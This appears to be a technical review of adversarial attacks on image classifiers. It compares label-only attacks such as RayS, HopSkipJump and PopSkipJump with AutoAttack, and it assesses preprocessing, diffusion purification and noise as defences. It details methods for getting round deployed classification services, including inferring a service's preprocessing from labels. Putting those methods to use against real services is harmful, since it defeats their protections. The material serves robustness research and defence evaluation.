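For comparison, Chen and Gu included standard adversarial training and TRADES, an established variant that balances accuracy on unmodified images against robustness. All five models were WideResNets. Chen and Gu drew 1,000 images at random from the CIFAR-10 test set, set the ℓ∞ limit at 0.031 and allowed RayS 40,000 queries per image. They also ran two 100-step white-box attacks. PGD-100 raises the cross-entropy loss. CW-100 takes the same kind of steps but raises a loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced, the highest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack.

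| Defence | Unmodified images | PGD-100 | CW-100 | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 85.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

On the two established models, RayS left 2 to 3.4 percentage points more accuracy than the stronger white-box attack, roughly as expected from an attack with less information. On the three newer models, it left 10 to 22 points less, far more than the standard error of about 1.6 points for 1,000 images can explain. Anyone who holds the weights can also run RayS, so the white-box accuracy figures for these models were too high.

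The models' ranking also changed. Adversarial Interpolation ranked first under PGD-100, and standard adversarial training ranked last, almost 25 points lower. Both established models were more robust than all three newer ones under RayS.

Chen and Gu also report the average distance to the decision boundary, which is the smallest ℓ∞ distance an attack finds for each test image, averaged over all of them. PGD can't provide this figure, because it searches only within the limit. RayS found average distances of 0.040 for TRADES and 0.038 for standard adversarial training, compared with 0.031 for Adversarial Interpolation, 0.030 for Feature Scattering and 0.029 for Sensible Adversarial Training. The average doesn't depend on the limit, so the lower robust accuracy of the three newer models did not result from testing at a limit of 0.031.

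### When the label-only attack is the weak one

Other label-only attacks would have overstated the robustness of these models. On the standard adversarially trained model, Sign-OPT left 85.1% accuracy and HopSkipJump left 76.8%, with the same limit and images, while PGD-100 left 50.6%. Relying on HopSkipJump would therefore have overstated the model's robust accuracy by at least 26 points, nearly as much as PGD-100 overstated that of Adversarial Interpolation. Both attacks also overestimated the average boundary distance, at 0.202 for Sign-OPT and 0.060 for HopSkipJump, whereas RayS showed that it was at most 0.038.

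HopSkipJump's results still gave reason to doubt the three newer models. It lowered their accuracy by 20.5 to 25.3 points, compared with 10.6 points for standard adversarial training and 13.8 for TRADES. On Adversarial Interpolation, it reduced accuracy to 70.5%, below the 75.3% left by PGD-100, which showed that PGD had missed errors. Chen and Gu suggest that label-only attacks in general may be able to detect falsely robust models, but that HopSkipJump's inefficiency limits its use for this.

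Sign-OPT's results would have raised little suspicion. The attack lowered the five models' accuracy by 1.4 to 6.8 points and left Sensible Adversarial Training with the highest accuracy, 88.2%.

### Was the loss to blame?

Chen and Gu think the other attacks failed because their losses were unreliable for choosing which perturbed image to pursue. Suppose two slightly perturbed images both get a confidence of 0.50 in the true class. For the first image, one wrong class has a confidence of 0.49. For the second, nine wrong classes share the rest equally, with about 0.06 each. The cross-entropy loss is 0.69 for both, although the first image is much closer to changing class. RayS instead compares distances from the original image to the decision boundary, and Chen and Gu argue that of two images on the boundary, the one closer to the original is clearly better.

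Two score-based attacks in the same experiment provide some support. SignHunter uses cross-entropy, and Square Attack uses the same loss as CW-100. Neither has access to gradients, yet their results resemble those of the white-box attack with the same loss:

| Defence | Cross-entropy: PGD-100 | Cross-entropy: SignHunter | CW loss: CW-100 | CW loss: Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 60.1% | 61.9% | 57.9% | 58.2% |
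| Feature Scattering | 70.4% | 67.3% | 54.8% | 55.3% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 75.3% | 73.6% | 68.9% | 69.0% |

The choice of loss evidently mattered more here than access to gradients, since both score-based attacks found far fewer errors than RayS despite having more information.

This argument has a weakness, because the example of the two images works against cross-entropy but not against the CW loss, which compares the true class directly with its closest rival. Yet CW-100 still left Adversarial Interpolation with 68.9% accuracy. Chen and Gu say that similar examples exist for the CW loss, and no doubt they do, since two images can have the same logit gap but be in places where it shrinks at different rates. But boundary distance is also only a local guide, so a greedy search like RayS can get stuck.

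Croce and Hein's experiments make it possible to separate the effect of the loss from that of the search. They attacked the same three defences with several losses and step sizes, always using 100 iterations and five restarts. One of their losses is new, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

Here $z_y$ is the true class's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the gap that the CW loss uses. Because it is divided by another gap between logits, multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change the loss, so the defence cannot flatten it the way distillation flattens cross-entropy.

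The table shows accuracy under ordinary PGD with short steps of $\epsilon/10$ and with long steps of $2\epsilon$. The allowed region is $2\epsilon$ wide in each pixel value, so a step of $2\epsilon$ moves every value with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its range. PGD then jumps between corners of the region, similar to those that RayS searches.

| Loss and step | Standard adversarial training | Sensible | Feature Scattering | Adversarial Interpolation |
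|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, short | 44.9% | 59.2% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Cross-entropy, long | 46.5% | 51.3% | 57.3% | 62.5% |
| CW, short | 46.0% | 56.9% | 56.0% | 67.0% |
| CW, long | 47.5% | 50.3% | 48.6% | 57.9% |
| DLR, short | 46.5% | 52.4% | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| DLR, long | 48.1% | 48.1% | 46.6% | 46.7% |

On the standard model, the loss and step size hardly matter, though long steps work slightly worse. On Adversarial Interpolation, changing the loss from cross-entropy to DLR lowers accuracy by 12.5 points when the steps are short, and lengthening the steps then lowers it by another 12.4. The other two models show the same pattern with smaller changes. Using DLR with long steps gives results close to RayS's on Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation.

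Chen and Gu's account is therefore about half right. The loss did mislead the attacks, but the attacks also took steps too short to explore enough of the permitted region. Croce and Hein think these defences probably distort the loss so much that ordinary gradient-based search no longer works well on it. They liken PGD with long steps to an informed random search.

Targeting specific classes made the attack stronger still. An untargeted attack moves toward whichever wrong class is closest at the moment, and may head for a boundary it can't reach within the limit. Croce and Hein ran their improved PGD with the DLR loss once for each of nine wrong classes and counted an image as robust only if every run failed. Compared with the untargeted version, this lowered accuracy by another 12.5 points on Sensible Adversarial Training, 11.7 on Feature Scattering and 11.9 on Adversarial Interpolation.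 Nine runs use more computation than five restarts, but the same change lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points on the standard model, so the extra computation is probably not the main reason for the larger drops.

### How far RayS was still too generous

AutoAttack combines that targeted attack with three others and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. The first of the three is the improved PGD with cross-entropy, which starts with steps of $2\epsilon$ and, whenever progress stalls, halves them and returns to the best image found so far. The second, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that produces an error. The third is Square Attack with 5,000 queries.

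In 2020, the same year as the RayS paper, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table compares the defences' original claims with the accuracy under each attack.

| Defence | Original claim | RayS | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 56.43% | 57.3% | 53.08% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 57.23% | 42.5% | 34.22% |
| Feature Scattering | 60.6% | 44.5% | 36.64% |
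| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7% | 46.9% | 36.45% |

RayS had still overstated the robust accuracy of the three newer defences by about 8 to 10 points. Its random sample was slightly easier than the full test set, judging by accuracy on unmodified images, but that explains only about one point of the gap. The perturbation limits were nearly the same, at 0.031 for RayS and 8/255 (about 1% larger) for AutoAttack on these three models. If AutoAttack's figures are close to the truth, RayS had revealed about two-thirds of the overstatement in each defence's claimed robust accuracy.

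It had also put TRADES clearly ahead of the three newer defences, as AutoAttack did. The order among the three changed slightly, but Feature Scattering and Adversarial Interpolation were only 0.19 points apart under AutoAttack.

The results for standard adversarial training are harder to compare. Chen and Gu's network kept 50.6% accuracy under PGD-100, while the one Croce and Hein tested kept about 45% under similar attacks, so the two networks probably had different weights. AutoAttack reduced the second network's accuracy to 44.04%, still well above that of all three newer defences.

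The original claims for all three defences were lower than Chen and Gu's PGD-100 figures. The RayS paper's headline drop of 28 points compares RayS with PGD, so it exaggerates how far the attack contradicted the published claims. Measured against those claims, the drops were 15 to 22 points. ICLR, a leading conference, had rejected two of the three defence papers. The third, Feature Scattering, had appeared at NeurIPS, another leading conference, in 2019.

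Overstated robustness claims were common well beyond these three. AutoAttack reduced accuracy below the originally reported figure for 48 of 49 non-random models, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

One of the largest differences involved a network whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, which makes its gradients unreliable. Its designers had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. FAB found no errors beyond those on unmodified images. The targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. With 10,000 queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0% on 500 images, so AutoAttack's combined figure of 18.50% was also too high.

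### Label-only checks in current evaluations

Chen and colleagues recommended HopSkipJump as a first test for new defences, and Chen and Gu proposed RayS as a sanity check. But according to *VanillaBench* (2026), the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness is RobustBench, which ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. None of AutoAttack's components is label-only, since even Square Attack needs the model's scores.

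Researchers are still developing label-only attacks. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) improves Opt and Sign-OPT with information from substitute models and suggests including the new attacks in robustness evaluations. *GuidedRay* (2026), an attack that aims for a chosen class, still uses RayS as a baseline.

AutoAttack is a sensible first test for an ordinary network whose weights are available, because it found substantially more errors than RayS on all three models whose robustness had been overstated. A label-only attack is still useful as a second check, because distorting the loss or the confidences cannot affect it as long as the labels stay the same.

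## Does preprocessing the input stop these attacks?

Preprocessing often defeats a label-only attack that ignores it, but an attacker who works out how the service preprocesses images can usually recover most of the lost effectiveness. Unlike a distorted loss, preprocessing can interfere with these attacks because it changes the image the model sees.

### Changes that never reach the model

The service returns $F(g(x))$, where $g$ is the preprocessing. Usually, $g$ maps many different images to the same output, so they get the same label. If an attacker only changes one of these images into another, the attacker learns nothing about the decision boundary from that query.

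Cropping is the simplest case. Suppose a service cuts the central 224 by 224 pixels out of a 256 by 256 image. This discards a border 16 pixels wide, which holds 23.4% of the pixels. HopSkipJump runs without information about the crop, so it adds random noise to the border too. That noise can't change the label, but it increases the size of the perturbation. If the perturbation is spread evenly, its ℓ2 norm over the whole image is 256/224, or 1.14 times, its norm over the part that reaches the model.

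Resizing can discard much more. Nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 keeps about one pixel in 21, so the ℓ2 norm of an evenly spread change is 1024/224 ≈ 4.57 times the norm of the part that falls on the kept pixels. Bilinear resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones, and bicubic resizing uses 16.

Quantisation rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, 17 apart on the 0 to 255 scale, and every value from 111 to 127 becomes 119. An attacker who raises a value from 120 to 127 therefore doesn't change what the classifier receives. JPEG compression instead rounds the strength of each frequency pattern in an 8 by 8 pixel block, more coarsely at lower quality settings.

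If rounding erases the differences between all of HopSkipJump's tiny probes in a batch, the classifier gives them the same label. The attack's estimate of the boundary's normal is then zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

### How much an unadapted attack loses

In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) put preprocessors in front of an undefended ImageNet ResNet-18. They ran the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and QEBA, a relative of HopSkipJump that draws its probes from a smaller space. Each attack had 5,000 queries per image on 1,000 random test images. The table shows the average ℓ2 distance that untargeted HopSkipJump found, first when it ignored the preprocessing and then when it accounted for it. With no preprocessing, the distance was 3.6.

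| Preprocessing | Attack ignores it | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bicubic | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resize, 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Quantise to 8 bits | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Quantise to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 8.9 | 2.3 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

For cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing, wasted changes explain almost the whole loss. Multiplying 3.6 by 1.14 gives 4.1, and multiplying it by 4.57 gives 16.5. The unadapted attack therefore did about as well as before on the pixels that reached the model. An attacker who later learned which pixels the service ignores could restore them to their original values and recover nearly the full loss without another query.

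These figures come from the best of several settings for each attack. The paper's headline claim that preprocessing makes attacks up to seven times less effective comes from comparing 3.7 with 28.5, the distance HopSkipJump reached against nearest-neighbour resizing at its default setting. Tuning the attack reduced that distance to 16.5. Tuning helped even more against 8-bit quantisation, reducing the distance from 29.1 to 5.0. Ordinary image files already store 8-bit values, so a default HopSkipJump run can fail badly even against a service with no deliberate defence.

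Sitawarin and colleagues gave targeted QEBA between 500 and 50,000 queries per image, and the distances levelled off after about 10,000. Even with the extra queries, the version that ignored the preprocessing never caught up with the version adapted to it.

### Working around the preprocessing

An attacker can bypass cropping and resizing if the service accepts images of different sizes. They crop or shrink the image themselves and submit it at the size the model uses, so the service's preprocessing doesn't change it. Any label-only attack can then work directly on the model's input. Afterwards, the attacker looks for the smallest change to the original, full-size image that the service will turn into the adversarial one. For cropping, this means putting the original border back, and for resizing, it means solving a system of linear equations, which has an exact solution.

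Quantisation and JPEG need another method, because the attacker can't avoid the rounding. Sitawarin and colleagues modified HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary's normal so that it uses the change that the model actually sees. In place of each random probe $\delta_i$, the sum contains

$$\delta_i' = g(x_t + \delta_i) - g(x_t) .$$

The attacker computes this on their own machine, so a probe that rounding erases adds nothing to the estimated direction, and each other probe contributes only the part that survives rounding. The attack then uses a smooth approximation of $g$ to convert that direction into a change to the original image. A final search shrinks that change, checking the label about ten times.

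An attacker who knows the preprocessor still has to tune the attack. Against JPEG at quality 60, the adapted attack reached 22.2 at its default setting, much worse than the 9.2 of a well-tuned attack that ignored the compression. With the best setting, the adapted attack reached 1.5. An attacker would have to find that setting by experiment, and the budget of 5,000 queries doesn't include the queries this would take.

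Adapting the attack to this JPEG compression also helps less when queries are few. With 500 queries, adaptation reduced targeted QEBA's distance by a factor of only 1.1, compared with 2.5 beyond 10,000 queries. JPEG may therefore still inconvenience an attacker with a small query budget. For nearest-neighbour resizing, adaptation reduced the distance by a factor of 4.5 to 4.8 at every budget.

### Finding out what the service does

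An attacker can infer common preprocessing from labels. The attacker starts with two images that the service puts in different classes and repeatedly reduces the difference between them, always keeping a pair with different labels. After about 40 queries, the images differ by one level in one pixel value. The pair straddles the decision boundary so closely that almost any disturbance will push both images to the same side.

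The attacker then guesses a preprocessor, say JPEG at quality 75, and alters both images in ways that this preprocessor would erase. If the guess is right, the model receives the same inputs as before, so both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, the alterations reach the model and at least one label will probably change. Repeating the test reduces the risk of accepting a wrong guess by chance.

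Sitawarin and colleagues tried to identify the preprocessing used by ImageNet classifiers hosted by Hugging Face, with ten randomly chosen models in each experiment. Finding the crop took 52 queries on average, and finding the JPEG quality took 70. Finding the resizing operation took 632 if the output could be any size from 200 to 800 pixels, but about 49 if the attacker tried only common sizes and methods. The attacker needs to do this only once per service, so it adds few queries compared with the thousands used per image. However, the method can only identify a preprocessor that the attacker thinks to test, so an unusual or secret transformation would be harder to find.

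### Has the decision boundary moved?

The experiments are clear evidence that preprocessing makes an unadapted attack less effective, but much weaker evidence that it moves the decision boundary away from the images.

Cropping and nearest-neighbour resizing provably leave the distance to the decision boundary unchanged. Both keep some pixels and discard the rest, so the squared length of a perturbation is the sum of its squared lengths over the kept and discarded pixels. Only changes to the kept pixels can affect the label, so the smallest successful perturbation does not change any discarded pixels. Its length therefore equals the distance to the boundary for the model without preprocessing.

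Bilinear resizing increases the ℓ2 distance somewhat. If a new pixel is the average of four old ones, changing it by an amount $a$ requires changing all four by $a$, and the ℓ2 norm of that change is $2a$. Unequal weights give a factor between 1 and 2. The adapted attack's distance of 6.0 is 1.7 times the distance without preprocessing, which is within this range. But the larger image has 21 times as many pixels, so the typical change per pixel is about a third as large as without preprocessing.

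Rounding can help the attacker as well as hinder them. In the 4-bit example, raising a value by one level, from 127 to 128, raises the model's input from 119 to 136. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of eight levels can push a value over this rounding threshold if it starts between 120 and 127. That range contains 8 of the 17 values that round to 119, and each success raises the model's input by 17 levels. The average shift is $17 \times 8/17 = 8$ levels, the same as without rounding. If the values are evenly distributed and the model responds roughly linearly, 4-bit quantisation therefore gives no protection on average under this limit.

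The attacker can reduce the ℓ2 distance by choosing to change the pixels closest to a threshold. This may explain why the adapted HopSkipJump found smaller distances with 4-bit quantisation and JPEG than with no preprocessing. Coarser images may also lower the network's confidence in the correct class. The distances are only upper limits, so they don't prove that the boundary moved closer, but they do show that with JPEG at quality 60 the average distance to the boundary was at most 1.5.

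The results for targeted attacks are more mixed. With 4-bit quantisation, adapted HopSkipJump needed an average distance of 39.3, compared with 32.2 without preprocessing. Neural-network preprocessors kept even more of their effect. Adaptation reduced the untargeted distance from 24.4 to 10.5 against SwinIR, a denoising network. Against two learned compressors, it reduced the distance from 25.1 to 15.8 and from 32.7 to 6.6. These tests used other image sizes and have no matching result without preprocessing, so it is unclear how much of the remaining distance is due to a more distant decision boundary and how much to an imperfect attack.

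### When resizing helps the attacker

If a service ignores most pixels when it shrinks a large image, an attacker can concentrate the change in the few it uses. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, exploited this by drawing HopSkipJump's probes at the model's resolution and projecting them back onto the larger image. They attacked an ImageNet ResNet-50 service that reduced images from 672 by 672 pixels to 224 by 224. They divided the ℓ2 distances by 3, the scaling ratio, to allow for the larger number of pixels. The table gives their median distances after 10,000 queries and the undivided distances calculated from those medians.

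| Attack | Scaled distance | Ordinary ℓ2 distance | Success within a scaled limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, no resizing | 1.78 | 1.78 | 33.0% |
| Large images, ignoring the resizing | 1.42 | 4.26 | 36.0% |
| Large images, using the resizing | 0.45 | 1.35 | 74.0% |
| Median filter, attack not adapted to it | 6.01 | 18.03 | 19.0% |
| Median filter, adapted attack | 1.24 | 3.72 | 39.2% |

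Much of the advantage comes from the division by 3. In ordinary ℓ2 distance, the adapted attack on large images improves only from 1.78 to 1.35. The scaled measure arguably reflects visibility better, because the same total change is spread over nine times as many pixels.

The median filter in the last two rows is a defence against image-scaling attacks. It replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood before the service resizes the image. To explain how this slows HopSkipJump, Gao and colleagues give the example of a neighbourhood with the values 1, 2 and 3. If the attack keeps raising the 2, the median stops at 3, and every further increase enlarges the perturbation without changing the model's input. They adapted the attack by replacing the median with a weighted average when working out which pixels to change. After 20,000 queries, the adapted attack still succeeded on only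 67% of images, compared with 90% without the filter. They could not get around a filter that picks pixels at random.

The researchers also tested an image-analysis service run by Tencent, using 3,000 queries per image, which cost $1.18. Within a scaled limit of 2, HopSkipJump succeeded on 51.7% of images when it exploited the resizing and on 21.8% when it submitted small images.

These gains and losses mostly apply to the ℓ2 norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, an attack can change ignored pixels up to the limit without reducing how much it can change the others. Cropping would therefore make RayS waste queries testing sign reversals in discarded pixels, but would not increase the measured size of its perturbations.

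### JPEG against an attack that ignores it

In some evaluations, JPEG compression appears to give considerable protection because the attack is not adapted to it. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, ran SurFree, a label-only attack that exploits the boundary's geometry without estimating its normal, against an ImageNet ResNet-50. They used 100 correctly classified images, an ℓ2 limit of 21 and 40,000 queries per image. Without a defence, the attack failed on 61% of the images. JPEG raised this to 78% at quality 85, but only to 72% at quality 75 and 64% at quality 60. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 81% to 78%, 76% and 74% at those three settings.

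Stronger JPEG compression protected fewer images, whereas it should have protected more if JPEG worked by removing the perturbation. This suggests that light compression disrupts SurFree's search, while heavy compression mainly reduces the classifier's accuracy. However, the differences are only a few times the sampling error.

Zimmer and colleagues propose compressing an image only when the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. At the decision boundary, two classes tie for first place, so neither can have a confidence above one half, while most ordinary images get a higher confidence. With compression quality 75 and a threshold of 0.3, 82% of the ImageNet images survived the attack, and accuracy on unmodified images fell by only one point. But the unprotected network confidently misclassifies images that are far enough past the boundary, so an attacker who adapts to the defense could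 aim for such images if the perturbation limit allows it.

The CIFAR-100 results are too erratic to measure the distance to the boundary. At quality 85, the share of surviving images was 47%, 90%, 51% and 94% at thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. These swings are much larger than the sampling error, which is about 5 points on 100 images, and accuracy on unmodified images hardly changed. SurFree probably got stuck in some runs but not in others.

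*From Attack to Defense* (2024) found median smoothing and JPEG compression effective against HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack. Both attacks had a 100% success rate before the defences were applied, which suggests that the researchers filtered finished adversarial images. Label-only attacks stop just beyond the decision boundary, so even a slight change to the image can restore the right label. An attacker who queries the protected service would look for an image that still fools the classifier after filtering.

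### From simple transformations to diffusion models

Guo, Rana and colleagues proposed transformations such as JPEG and random cropping as defences in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2018). Sitawarin and colleagues describe such defences as largely ineffective against white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can run the real transformation but compute the gradient as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation works against JPEG and simple filters because they barely alter an image. It works much less well against diffusion models, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

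A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, and it can generate a picture by starting from pure noise. Diffusion purification uses it to clean the input. The defence first mixes the image with random noise $n$:

$$\tilde{x} = \sqrt{a}\,x + \sqrt{1-a}\;n ,$$

where $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and each entry of $n$ has a standard deviation of 1. The model then removes the noise, usually in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result. The hope is that the noise drowns the perturbation and that the model reconstructs a natural image without it.

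Suppose $a = 0.9$ and pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that a change of 8/255 becomes 0.063. Mixing shrinks the change to 0.060 and adds noise of about 0.32 per value, more than five times as much. But averaging over an 8 by 8 patch reduces the noise to 0.32/8 = 0.04, so a perturbation that raises the whole patch is still larger than the noise. Purification should therefore be better at removing fine perturbations than coarse ones.

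The best-known version, DiffPure, appeared in 2022 with a claimed robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), this figure came from AutoAttack with estimated gradients. Computing the exact gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and the gradient changes each time because the defence adds fresh noise. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether such tests were strong enough, and *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced an attack designed for these defences.

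*ADBM* (2024) then ran 200 steps of PGD with the full gradient, averaged over 20 random draws at each step. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 45.83%, while its accuracy on unmodified images was 90.49%. About 25 points of the robust accuracy originally claimed were therefore due to weak attacks. The 45.83% is close to the 44.04% that a standard adversarially trained network kept under AutoAttack, although the attacks differ. Undefended networks normally fall to almost zero under white-box attack, so purification does seem to move the decision boundary, unless a stronger attack removes the remaining robust accuracy.

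More recent tests give reason for caution:

- *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a weaker purifier with only nine steps, and 100 iterations of PGD left 14.1% of 64 images correct on a worst-case count. The purifier's output varies, so some of the errors may be chance.
- *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard purifiers under DiffBreak, an attack that makes coarse changes. This test used 64 images and limited perceptual similarity instead of a norm, so it doesn't refute a claim about changes of up to 8/255.

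DiffBreak's success fits the averaging argument. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often weaken or redirect the perturbation. Evaluation remains difficult even with full access, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) lists memory and randomness as obstacles.

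All of these are white-box results. *Purify++* (2023) tested diffusion purification without access to gradients, but its two attacks, Square Attack and SPSA, both use confidence scores. A literature search found no label-only test, though one may exist. The white-box figures don't show how often label-only attacks would succeed, because a label-only attacker may find far fewer errors. The fresh noise would also disrupt binary searches and RayS's one-query check. However, RayS starts by brightening the whole picture, and DPAttack can start from large coloured squares. Such coarse changes are the most likely to survive purification, so attacks that use them would be sensible to test first.

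## Does randomising the classifier stop these attacks?

Randomising a classifier's answers defeats most label-only attacks that rely on an image getting the same label every time. An attack designed for noisy answers can get past much of this protection, but it sometimes needs dozens of times as many queries. There is little evidence that randomness by itself moves the decision boundary away from the images.

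### How a few wrong answers mislead an attack

Suppose a service returns a wrong answer to 5% of queries, at random. A binary search of 20 steps has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of getting every answer right. If the attacker submits each image three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate per step falls to 0.7% and the chance of an error-free search rises to 86%, but the search takes three times as many queries. If 10% of answers are wrong, the chances are 12% with single answers and 57% with a majority of three.

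The earlier an error occurs in the search, the further it can shift the result, from up to half the line's length at the first step to up to 1/1,024 of it at the tenth. Even a shift of 1/1,024 is too large for HopSkipJump, because on a CIFAR-10 image a typical probe moves only about 1/170,000 of the line's length towards or away from the boundary. If the search ends further than that from the boundary, almost all the probes have the same true label, and their sum is a poor estimate of the boundary's normal.

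In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) tested randomisation on 500 MNIST digits by replacing a fixed share of the classifier's labels with random wrong ones. The PopSkipJump attack is their version of HopSkipJump for noisy classifiers. The table gives the median border distance, with the median number of queries in brackets. The border distance is the ℓ2 distance from the original image to the decision boundary in the direction that the attack found, divided by the square root of the number of pixel values.

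| Labels flipped | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.006 (14,270) |
| 5% | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.006 (17,856) |
| 10% | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) | 0.006 (17,931) |

With 5% of labels flipped, HopSkipJump's distance almost quadrupled. Tripling the queries and taking a majority vote brought it back to 0.007, but with 10% flipped, the majority vote was no longer enough. PopSkipJump's distance hardly changed, and it used about a quarter more queries than without noise.

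The Boundary Attack did far worse. Its median distance rose about 34-fold with 5% of labels flipped, and taking a majority vote over three answers didn't help. This attack keeps any image that the classifier appears to get wrong, so one false answer can make it keep a correctly classified image. Over the roughly 27,500 images it tested, the 0.7% error rate left after voting would still produce up to 200 false answers.

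### A search that can change its mind

PopSkipJump replaces ordinary binary search with a Bayesian version, which assigns a probability to every possible position of the boundary and updates these probabilities after each answer. If the flip rate is 5% and the boundary is equally likely to lie in either half of the line, and the classifier returns a wrong label for the midpoint, the odds are 19 to 1 that the boundary lies between the midpoint and the original. A second wrong label at the midpoint raises the odds to 361 to 1, while a correct one returns them to even.

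The full method also allows for a boundary that isn't sharp. Let $u$ run from 0 at the current adversarial image to 1 at the original. PopSkipJump assumes that the classifier names the original's true class with probability

$$p(u) = q + (1-2q)\,\sigma\big(s(u-z)\big), \qquad \sigma(v) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4v}} .$$

Here $z$ is the position of the boundary, $s$ is the steepness of the change from one answer to the other, and $q$ is a flip rate that applies everywhere on the line. The boundary is sharp when $s$ is infinite. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues plotted the actual probabilities along search lines for two images and found curves of this shape. They report similar plots for almost every other image they checked.

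The search begins by treating every combination of values on a grid as equally likely. On MNIST, the grid has 101 positions, 31 degrees of steepness and two flip rates, or 6,262 combinations. After each answer, the attack recalculates the probability of every combination and chooses the next image based on the expected information gain. Every ten queries or so, it calculates how many probes it would need to estimate the boundary's normal. It stops when ten more search queries would save ten probes or fewer.

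### How many probes the normal needs

PopSkipJump then sends enough probes to match the accuracy that HopSkipJump would expect without noise. If $C$ is the cosine between HopSkipJump's estimate and the true normal, the required number is

$$n \approx \frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{\alpha^2},$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the label depends on the direction of the probe. For a sharp boundary, with the probes centred on it, $\alpha = (1-2q)\sqrt{2/\pi}$. The number of probes therefore grows as $1/(1-2q)^2$.

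A flipped label makes the attack add a probe that it should subtract, or the reverse. On average, each flipped label cancels the contribution of one correct label, so a flip rate of $q$ leaves a fraction $1-2q$ of the useful signal. The random part of the sum stays as large as before, and the ratio of signal to randomness improves only with the square root of the number of probes. Restoring the original ratio therefore takes 1.23 times as many probes at a flip rate of 5%, 1.56 times as many at 10%, and 25 times as many at 40%, while at 50% the labels carry no information and no number of probes is enough.

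In the MNIST test, PopSkipJump used 1.25 times as many queries at a 5% flip rate and 1.26 times as many at 10%. These figures are probably so similar because the grid had two flip rates and the attack could not distinguish 5% from 10% precisely.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran HopSkipJump on deterministic classifiers with up to five times its usual number of probes. The extra probes improved each round, but the distance reached with a given total number of queries stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the exact number of probes isn't essential to PopSkipJump's efficiency.

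The length of the probes matters much more. PopSkipJump's probes are 0.28 times the current distance to the original image on MNIST and 0.185 times on CIFAR-10, hundreds of times longer than HopSkipJump's. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump worked about as well with probes of this length on deterministic networks. When the classifier instead picked each label at random, weighted by its confidence in each class, HopSkipJump with majority voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump to reach the same distance. Using the longer probes in HopSkipJump removed much of that gap, though PopSkipJump remained more efficient.

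### Noise that acts mainly near the boundary

A defender would rarely flip labels at random for all images, because this causes errors as often for ordinary customers as for attackers. Adding a little noise to each submitted image affects attackers more, because label-only attacks submit many images right beside the decision boundary, where noise can change the label. Most ordinary images lie far enough from the boundary to keep their labels.

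Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, added fresh Gaussian noise to every query. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value, or about 2.6 levels out of 255, the noise changed the label of 2% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images but about 25% of the labels during four label-only attacks. Accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.3% to 90.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% on ImageNet.

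The attacks nearly collapsed. The table shows success rates on 250 ImageNet images with 20,000 queries each and an ℓ2 limit of 5.

| Attack | No defence | Noise of 0.001 | Noise of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
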